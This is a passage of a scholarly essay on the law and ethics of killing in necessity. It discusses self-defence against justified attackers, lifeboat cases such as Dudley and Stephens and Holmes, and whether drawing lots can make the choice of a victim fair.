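Australian legislatures disagree on whether people may defend themselves against lawful force. *10.4 Self-defence*, the Attorney-General's Department's guide to the federal criminal code, sets out a rule that supports Tatting. A person cannot plead self-defence if he was responding to conduct he knew was lawful. The code adds that conduct is not lawful merely because the person responsible for it escapes criminal responsibility. According to the guide, people may therefore defend themselves against someone they know to be too young or too mentally impaired to be criminally responsible, but not against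 an official they know to be acting lawfully.

Even under this rule, Parker would probably have a defence. A sick boy who wakes to find a man standing over him with a knife is unlikely to know that the attack is lawful. The rule would deny a defence only to a victim who understood the legal case for killing him, and it seems perverse to make his right to resist depend on his ignorance. It is also unclear which defences make conduct lawful. The code describes even self-defence as a reason why a person "is not criminally responsible", and a lack of criminal responsibility does not by itself make an act lawful. A court would have to decide whether necessity makes an act lawful or only removes criminal responsibility.

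New South Wales has the opposite rule. Under its *Crimes Amendment (Self-defence) Act 2001*, self-defence is "not excluded merely because" the other person's conduct is lawful. The model directions in the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Self-defence* require jurors to consider whether the accused believed his act was necessary to defend himself, and whether it was a reasonable response to the situation as he saw it. The prosecution must disprove at least one of these. If Parker believed he had to stab Dudley but the jury found the stabbing unreasonable, he would be guilty of manslaughter rather than murder. The word "merely" probably allows jurors to consider whether an attack was lawful when they decide what was reasonable, but they would not have to convict Parker just because Dudley was justified.

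The ban on resisting lawful force is therefore a choice that legislatures can make or reject. It is easiest to defend when the force does the victim little harm. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, the owner who had to leave the sloop tied up risked only damage to his dock. Someone who submits to a lawful arrest can argue his case in court later. Parker could not have contested his killing afterwards, so a rule that works in those cases may not be acceptable when the lawful act is a killing.

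Tatting's argument also assumes that Parker would have no excuse. Even if his resistance were unlawful, German law might excuse him, though English law probably would not.

### The workman with a grenade

Philosophers examine the same problem with a version of the trolley case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Defensive Trolley. A passer-by is about to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards a workman, who can stop her only by throwing a grenade that will destroy the switch and kill her. If he throws it, the trolley will hit the five, and six people will die instead of one. Many people still think he may throw it, and also think she is justified in turning the trolley.

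The fullest exchange on this question concerns a similar case from war. In *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, McMahan imagines five airmen who are about to bomb a military target. The raid will save 100 civilians, but debris will kill five villagers in a neighbouring neutral country. He stipulates that the raid is justified. The villagers have an anti-aircraft gun and must decide whether to shoot the plane down.

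The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff thinks they may fight back. In *The Liability of Justified Attackers* (2016), he points out that the villagers infringe nobody's rights by living in their village, whereas the airmen are about to infringe theirs. The villagers have done nothing to lose their right to life, and he sees no reason why they should have lost the right to defend it. In his view, an attacker who threatens unjust harm is liable to defensive force even if he has an excellent reason for the attack, so the workman may throw the grenade.

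McMahan once thought the villagers could shoot, but he has changed his mind. He still thinks they may save themselves harmlessly, for instance by jamming the plane's bomb doors by remote control. He also thinks the workman may block the passer-by's switch, since the workman does not have to turn the trolley towards himself. The five will die, but preventing a rescue is less serious than killing. McMahan illustrates the difference with a murderous attacker who is also a surgeon due to save two patients tomorrow. The victim may kill him even though the patients will then die, but may not throw a grenade that would also kill two bystanders. McMahan thinks even harmless blocking would be wrong if enough lives were at stake.

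McMahan argues that the workman may not kill the passer-by. In his view, liability depends on how unavoidable harm can be most justly distributed, and justice gives no reason to direct it at someone who is acting with moral justification. He adds that if the airmen were liable, even the enemy soldiers who were threatening the 100 civilians would be entitled to shoot the airmen down to protect the villagers.

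Steinhoff answers this last point well by distinguishing between a person's having no right not to be killed and someone else's having a good reason to kill them. An old oak has no right not to be felled, but that does not justify felling it. Shooting down the plane would save five people but kill 105, so a neutral outsider would have no good reason to do it, though the villagers' relatives might.

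Steinhoff also thinks McMahan's position has an ugly consequence. Suppose 500 neighbours, each with an anti-aircraft gun, try to protect the five villagers. If the airmen are not liable, the neighbours are threatening them unjustly and become liable. The airmen could then apparently kill all 500 to save 100 people. McMahan might excuse the neighbours, but on his account a person can be liable without being to blame, so an excuse would not remove their liability.

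Quong agrees with McMahan that the passer-by is not liable, because she acts in spite of the workman's right rather than as though he had none. But Quong thinks the workman may give priority to his own life and kill her, at least when this does not prevent the five from being saved. This would be the case if she had already turned the trolley and he could derail it only with an explosion that would kill her.

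McMahan objects that this permission would justify too much. Most people think it is worse to kill innocent people on purpose than as a side effect. If the villagers may deliberately kill five airmen who are not liable, it seems they may also jam the bomb doors when doing so would kill six innocent bystanders as a side effect. Few people would allow that. Quong's condition about the rescue does not answer the objection, since McMahan could change the example so that the 100 civilians are already safe.

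Frowe argues that the workman may not do anything to stop the passer-by from turning the trolley. On her view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people usually have a duty to save others when they have a lesser-evil justification for doing so. If the passer-by has a duty to turn the trolley, the workman cannot also be permitted to prevent it, even harmlessly. Nor may he kill the passer-by to save himself once the five are safe, because she is not liable to be killed and killing her would not be the lesser evil.

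Frowe's argument depends on the passer-by having a duty to turn the trolley, and most philosophers who have considered the question think turning it is optional. Even if the passer-by has a duty, it does not obviously follow that the workman must let her perform it. If two parents are swimming towards the only life preserver, each may have a duty to get it for his own child, and neither has to let the other take it. Frowe could reply that the passer-by's duty is impartial, unlike a parent's. But she would still need to explain why one person's impartial duty requires another person to give up his life.

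### Parker and the passengers

The lifeboat cases differ from the trolley case because the victim's resistance need not prevent the rescue. If Parker had fought back and killed Dudley, one person would still have died, and the three survivors could have eaten Dudley's body instead.

Steinhoff's view plainly allows Parker to use the knife. Quong's probably does too, since the rescue can go ahead. Quong's ban on using a victim's body does not rule this out, because Parker would be killing Dudley to stop the attack, not to get food.

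McMahan and Frowe would not let Parker kill a justified attacker merely to save himself. But if Dudley may kill one person so that three can live, Parker can apparently make the same claim. McMahan accepts that two people can each be justified in trying to kill the other. In his example, guards in the Colosseum will kill two prisoners unless they fight each other to the death. He says the same applies to two people who climb at the same moment into a lifeboat that can hold only one.

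Parker's claim is weaker in one respect, because he was the least likely to survive. Suppose that, after a killing, each surviving man would have an 80 per cent chance of rescue, but Parker, if alive, only 30 per cent. If Dudley kills Parker, the expected number of survivors is 2.4. If Parker kills Dudley, it is 1.9. Someone who considers only these totals would let Dudley attack but forbid Parker to resist. Parker would lose his right to defend himself because he was ill, which is a strong objection to deciding by expected survivors alone.

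If Dudley was not justified, Parker's case is much easier for Steinhoff and McMahan, who would both let Parker fight back. The case is harder for Quong. Dudley prayed for forgiveness, and he may have believed that the other lives outweighed Parker's right to live. On Quong's account, such a mistake does not make an attacker liable. Parker would then have only a personal permission to defend himself, which a stranger could not use to protect him.

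On the *William Brown*, Frank Askin fought back. If the longboat really was about to sink, clinging to his seat would not have saved him unless someone else went overboard, so his resistance was less harmless than blocking a switch. But throwing out a sailor of the same weight would have helped everyone else just as much. If the crew was justified, Steinhoff would let Askin throw the sailor out, and Quong probably would too. Frowe would forbid Askin even to hold on. McMahan might let him hold on but would not let him throw a sailor overboard, unless Askin could also claim to be choosing the lesser evil.

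Under Baldwin's rule about surplus sailors, Askin needed none of these theories, because he could resist those sailors as he could any other unlawful attackers.

### When others are asked to help

Galloway imagines an observer in another lifeboat who shoots the cabin boy so that the starving men can eat him. The observer gains nothing, yet Galloway expects people to be much more reluctant to justify this than turning the trolley. But if necessity justified Dudley in killing the boy, outsiders would ordinarily be allowed to help him, so the observer would seem to be justified too.

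Parker might instead have called to the observer for help. If Dudley was justified, none of the four philosophers would readily let a neutral stranger kill Dudley. Steinhoff would require a special reason, such as a family tie. Quong gives the permission to fight back to Parker himself, though some defenders of that permission would extend it to people who love him. In the bomber case, McMahan would not even let a neutral outsider jam the bomb doors, and he thinks an outsider might be entitled to stop the villagers from jamming them, though not by killing them. Frowe would presumably forbid an outsider to do what the victim himself may not do.

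The law would have to make clear whether someone in the position of Brooks, who had opposed the killing, could intervene. He could have seized Dudley's arm if the killing was unlawful, but doing so would have been an assault if the killing was lawful and the law forbade resistance to lawful force. It is hard to believe that Brooks would have deserved a conviction for saving the boy. This may be a better objection to justifying Dudley's act than the case of Tatting's revolver, because someone desperate to save himself may need only an excuse, whereas Brooks would have been protecting someone else.

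### Letting both sides fight lawfully

Some writers find it paradoxical that two people could each be justified in trying to kill the other. Steinhoff shows that one version is impossible. If the villagers have a right that nobody interfere with their self-defence, the airmen cannot have a right to interfere with it. But he thinks the importance of the raid may still justify the airmen in shooting back.

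The law can avoid the contradiction by allowing each side to fight without requiring either to give way. Baldwin took this approach in *Holmes* when he discussed equals struggling for a plank. Galloway similarly treats a justification as a right to choose rather than a finding that the choice was best. He would let a worker in the path of a trolley divert it towards a colleague, because he thinks the law should tolerate some selfishness. If the colleague also had a switch, the same reasoning would seem to let him send the trolley back.

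A law that permitted both the killing and the resistance would leave the outcome to strength. Parker was too weak to fight three men, so permission to resist would have done him little good unless others could help him. But if both sides could call on helpers, the fight might kill more people than the original danger, and a police officer who arrived during it would not know whom to stop.

Lawful resistance also weakens the case for the original killing. In the grenade case, turning the trolley reduces the number of deaths from five to one if the workman does not resist. Suppose he has a 50 per cent chance of hitting the switch and the passer-by, which would kill her and the five, and that only he dies if he misses. The expected number of deaths is then 3.5, so turning the trolley saves an average of 1.5 lives instead of four. If his chance of success were above 80 per cent, fewer people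 would die on average if she left the switch alone.

A legislature could instead forbid the workman to throw the grenade but excuse him if he did. The passer-by could then defend herself, strangers would have no right to join his attack, and he would escape punishment if he survived. This arrangement protects the rescue better than letting both sides fight. But an innocent man would still be legally in the wrong for refusing to let someone kill him.

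## How a victim may be chosen: lots, consent and the duties of a crew

Under Justice Baldwin's rules in *Holmes*, a passenger could resist sailors who simply picked him to die, but if he had lost a fair draw among equals, the others could force him to submit. For Baldwin, the method of choosing the victim helped to decide whether the killing was lawful, but Lord Coleridge gave it no such weight.

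### Sailors before passengers

In his charge to the jury, as reported in *United States v. Holmes*, Baldwin compared a ship to a stagecoach or a steamboat. The owner takes a fare and controls the journey, while the passenger must follow instructions but is not bound to risk his life. He concluded that the sailors must face the danger, except for the captain and the seamen needed to work the boat.

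Dallas, for the prosecution, traced this duty to the sailors' pay. The law gave seamen a claim on the ship for their wages even if only a nail of it survived, and he argued that they earned this protection by accepting the risks. But an ordinary seaman's wages seem too low to be fair payment for a promise to die. The crew's duty is better based on the passengers' dependence, because the passengers had entrusted their safety to people who knew how to handle a boat and were used to acting together.

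The defence replied that the wreck had ended the sailors' contract, and that Holmes should not lose his rights "because he wore a roundabout [a short jacket] instead of a frock coat". In refusing a new trial, the court answered that it would be senseless to release a sailor from his duty just when passengers most needed it. This is a good answer, but it doesn't settle how far the duty extends. A sailor might only have to refrain from killing passengers to save himself, or he might have to leave the boat before any of them. The first duty was enough to convict Holmes. Baldwin came close to the second when he said that sacrificing a passenger for an unneeded sailor would be the hardest choice of all, but he did not say that passengers could throw such a sailor out.

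Passengers have a better chance of surviving if the spare sailors go first than if they draw lots with the passengers. The longboat held nine crewmen and 32 passengers, and about 16 passengers, or half, died. Suppose 16 people had to go overboard and the boat needed five sailors. If the four spare sailors had gone first, 12 passengers would have had to follow, so each passenger's risk would have been 37.5 per cent. If the spare sailors had drawn lots with the passengers, everyone in the draw would have faced a risk of about 44 per cent.

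The *Mignonette* carried no passengers, so the only special duty aboard was the captain's duty to his crew. Baldwin would have spared a captain who was needed to navigate the boat. But Dudley's boat was drifting, probably more than 1,000 miles from land, and his seamanship could do little for the others, so he had no good claim to be left out of a draw.

### Lots at midnight

Baldwin's second principle was that people in equal positions must have equal chances. He recommended drawing lots because he saw no other way to prevent "partiality and oppression, violence and conflict". He also described the practice as a kind of appeal to God, but his argument from equality does not depend on that.

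The defence objected that nobody could hold a lottery at midnight in a sinking boat. Baldwin answered that a crew with time to draw lots beforehand should have done so, unless a new cause of danger had brought on the disaster. The mate had spoken of lots that morning, so the people in the boat could have drawn them in daylight and used the result only if they had to.

The boat had leaked from the start, and the weather mostly hastened what the mate had already predicted, which weakens the answer the defence might have given, that the rising sea and the ice were new dangers. A more serious objection is that an early draw might have caused the fight Baldwin wanted to avoid, since the losers would have had all day to think about the result.

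Sparing married couples, which the defence had called more humane than drawing lots, put the whole risk on people travelling without a spouse. A draw could have given each couple a single lot, so that the spouses stayed or went together.

In the England and Wales High Court, Coleridge mistook Baldwin's lottery for a vote. A vote would be much worse than drawing lots because the strong could agree to choose the weak, and Dudley and Stephens already had two of the four votes on the *Mignonette*. Coleridge gave no separate argument against lots, and he needed none if nobody may kill an innocent person to survive. But two of his objections, that the men chose the weakest and that the killer judged his own case, apply much less to drawing lots.

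### Protection against self-serving choices

A lottery affects the decision whether to kill as well as the choice of victim. In the earlier example of four starving people, each survivor of a killing has an 80 per cent chance of rescue, so anyone who enters a fair draw to choose the victim has a 60 per cent chance. A man who can make sure that someone else dies therefore improves his chances by killing whenever waiting offers him less than 80 per cent, but if he has to enter the draw, a killing improves them only when waiting offers less than 60 per cent.

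If everyone would be rescued or lost together, 60 per cent is also the point below which killing one man increases the expected number of survivors. Between 60 and 80 per cent, a killing makes things worse for the group, and a man who can choose the victim gains from it while a man who shares the risk does not. This partly answers Coleridge's question about who is to judge the necessity, provided that nobody rigs the draw.

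The men's judgment may be unreliable, since fear can lead all of them to give up hope too soon. Baldwin therefore left the final decision on necessity to a jury. He warned that if the sailors' opinion were enough, the passengers' would be too, and passengers might outnumber a crew ten to one.

### Taurek's coin and the weakest man

Drawing lots can reduce the expected number of survivors when some people are more likely to survive than others. If Parker again has a 30 per cent chance of rescue after someone else's death, and each of the three men has an 80 per cent chance, a four-way draw leaves about 2.0 expected survivors, compared with 2.4 from killing Parker. The draw is not perfectly fair to Parker either, because his overall chance of survival would be 22.5 per cent and each of the men's would be 60 per cent.

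Philosophers have debated a similar problem in rescue cases. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) discussed Foot's example of a scarce drug that can save either one patient or five. If all six were strangers to him, he would toss a coin to give each a 50 per cent chance, and he would do the same even if there were fifty people on one side. He denied that five deaths are simply worse than one, because each patient stands to lose one life and nobody suffers all five losses. He thought that adding up the losses treats people like valuable objects in a fire. Ben Bradley interprets Taurek's view as resting on the principle that everyone should have the greatest chance of survival compatible with everyone else having the same chance.

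Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that saving the five also treats people equally, because each person counts for one and so more people count for more. He also rejected one argument for tossing a coin. The sixth patient may keep his own drug to save himself, but it does not follow that a stranger with nothing to lose may ignore the numbers. Parfit agreed that a coin toss has some value because it gives the sixth patient a chance, but he thought saving the five matters more. Needing the whole dose is bad luck, and a coin toss can only move that bad luck to other people.

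Other philosophers look for a compromise. *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* (Saunders 2009) argues that lotteries weighted by the number of people in each group can be fair. Such a lottery would give the five a five-in-six chance and the sixth patient one in six. It would save 4.3 people on average, compared with three for a coin toss and five for always saving the greater number. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* accepts that numbers count but still supports tossing a coin between a group of 1,000,000 and a group of 1,000,001, where equal chances can matter more than one extra life.

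This dispute hardly matters if the four men in a boat are equally strong. Three will remain whoever dies, so drawing lots loses no additional lives, and Parfit thought that tossing a coin to choose between two strangers has some benefit without any loss. The dispute matters only because Parker was weaker, and many people would accept a loss of 0.4 of a life to avoid a rule that always picks the sick.

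The coin toss does not, however, justify killing the loser. Taurek was writing about someone who hands out a drug. He thought that if the five attacked the sixth patient to take a drug that belonged to him, they would be murderers and he could defend himself. A person can therefore believe in equal chances of rescue and still agree with Coleridge about killing.

### The person nearest death

Dudley might have said that he chose Parker because Parker had the least time left to live. The jury's finding in *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens* that Parker was likely to die first gives this some support. The jury also found that killing Parker was no more necessary than killing any of the other men. The two findings are consistent, because any man's body would have fed the others, but Parker might have lost the fewest days of life by being killed.

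A rule that picks the person nearest death is still dangerous. Whoever controls the water can decide who becomes the weakest, and sick people would have good reason to hide their illness. The rule also has a narrow range, because the others can wait and eat the body if the weakest person is about to die, and have little reason to choose him if he may live about as long as they will. Starving men who want to live are badly placed to judge how long each of them has left.

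In some emergencies, such as those of the conjoined twins and the ladder at Zeebrugge, there is only one possible victim. Tamblyn thinks the same is true of the passengers on a hijacked airliner that is about to hit an occupied building. Drawing lots would be pointless in these cases, and nobody can accuse the killer of favouritism. But the victim has not agreed to anything, which is one reason Tamblyn objects to Brooke's phrase "self-designated". The other is that being joined endangered both twins.

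Being the only possible victim is a matter of luck, and not obviously fairer than losing a draw. Suppose that surgeons could have saved either twin, but not both, and that the two had equally good prospects. Tamblyn's rule would forbid the operation because neither twin was the only possible victim, so both would die. A coin toss would give each an even chance of a normal life. It is hard to see why the law should permit surgeons to kill a twin who never had a chance but forbid a killing that gives both twins a chance.

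### Brooks, Whetmore and refusing to take part

When Dudley proposed drawing lots, Brooks refused. Baldwin did not say whether the others could force anyone to take part. If Brooks had stayed out while the other three drew, and had then shared the food, his chance of survival would have been 80 per cent and theirs about 53 per cent, assuming equal strength. The others could reasonably have refused to feed someone who wanted the benefit without the risk. But Brooks opposed killing the boy too, so he may have objected to any killing.

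Fuller built his story of the cave explorers around a similar refusal. Whetmore had proposed the lottery and supplied the dice, but before anyone threw them he changed his mind and asked to wait another week. The others threw for him, he agreed that the throw was fair, and he lost.

Fuller's five judges disagree about the survivors' murder convictions. Chief Justice Truepenny upholds them because the statute makes no exception for such a killing, but he wants the executive to show mercy. Foster would acquit, partly because of the men's agreement and partly because he thinks convicting them would not deter anyone. Tatting finds the arguments so evenly balanced that he withdraws. Keen upholds the convictions because the men killed Whetmore wilfully, and he thinks a judge's moral opinions are irrelevant. Handy would acquit because 90 per cent of the public want the men released or given a token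 punishment. The court is tied, so the convictions and the sentence of hanging stand.

Of the five judges, only Foster relies on the agreement, and Whetmore had withdrawn from it. Tatting objects that Foster puts the law of contract above the law against murder. The objection is good even if Whetmore's promise was sincere. A man who has promised a kidney may change his mind on the way to the operating theatre, and the surgeon may not force him to go through with it, even though the patient was relying on him. Whetmore also withdrew before he knew the result, so he was not trying to escape a bad throw. He thought the killing should wait, and the fairness of the dice had no bearing on whether he was right.

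Someone who withdraws only after losing behaves worse, because he would have let another man die under the same rule. He can be blamed for that, but breaking a promise does not normally cost a person his right to life. Tamblyn points out that the law would not help the others even if the loser kept his word, because consent is no defence to murder. He contrasts this with four people who have only three life jackets and agree on who will go without. The person without a jacket dies from the danger they all faced, and nobody has to kill him.

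### Whether a fair draw can justify a killing

If killing is not already permissible, a fair draw cannot make it so. If a hospital drew lots among its healthy visitors and cut up the loser for his organs, each visitor would have an equal chance, but the killing would still be murder. The visitors were safe before the draw and gained nothing in return for the risk.

Sailors in a lifeboat all face the same death, and drawing lots can improve every man's chance of survival, so the scheme can be defended even to the man who loses. An honest draw could complete the justification for someone who accepts that saving three lives can override one person's right, and who objects to Parker's killing mainly because the men picked him. The Model Penal Code's commentary leaves room for this by requiring that the choice of who lives not be unfair. The case is strongest if everyone enters freely and the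 loser still accepts the result. If the others force someone to take part, they can appeal only to fairness, and they must still explain why he has to risk his life in a draw for a killing he opposes.

For Coleridge or Lord Mackay, drawing lots would make the killing less bad but not permissible. The loser would still be an innocent person whom nobody had authority to kill. A court might reasonably show more mercy to a crew that drew lots than to men who chose the sick boy to avoid any risk to themselves.

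After Brooks's refusal, Dudley and Stephens, who both wanted a killing, could have drawn lots between themselves instead of choosing Parker. On the same figures, each would have had a 40 per cent chance of survival, whereas the jury found that nobody had an appreciable chance without a killing. The killing would still have been murder in English law, but the victim would have agreed to take the risk.
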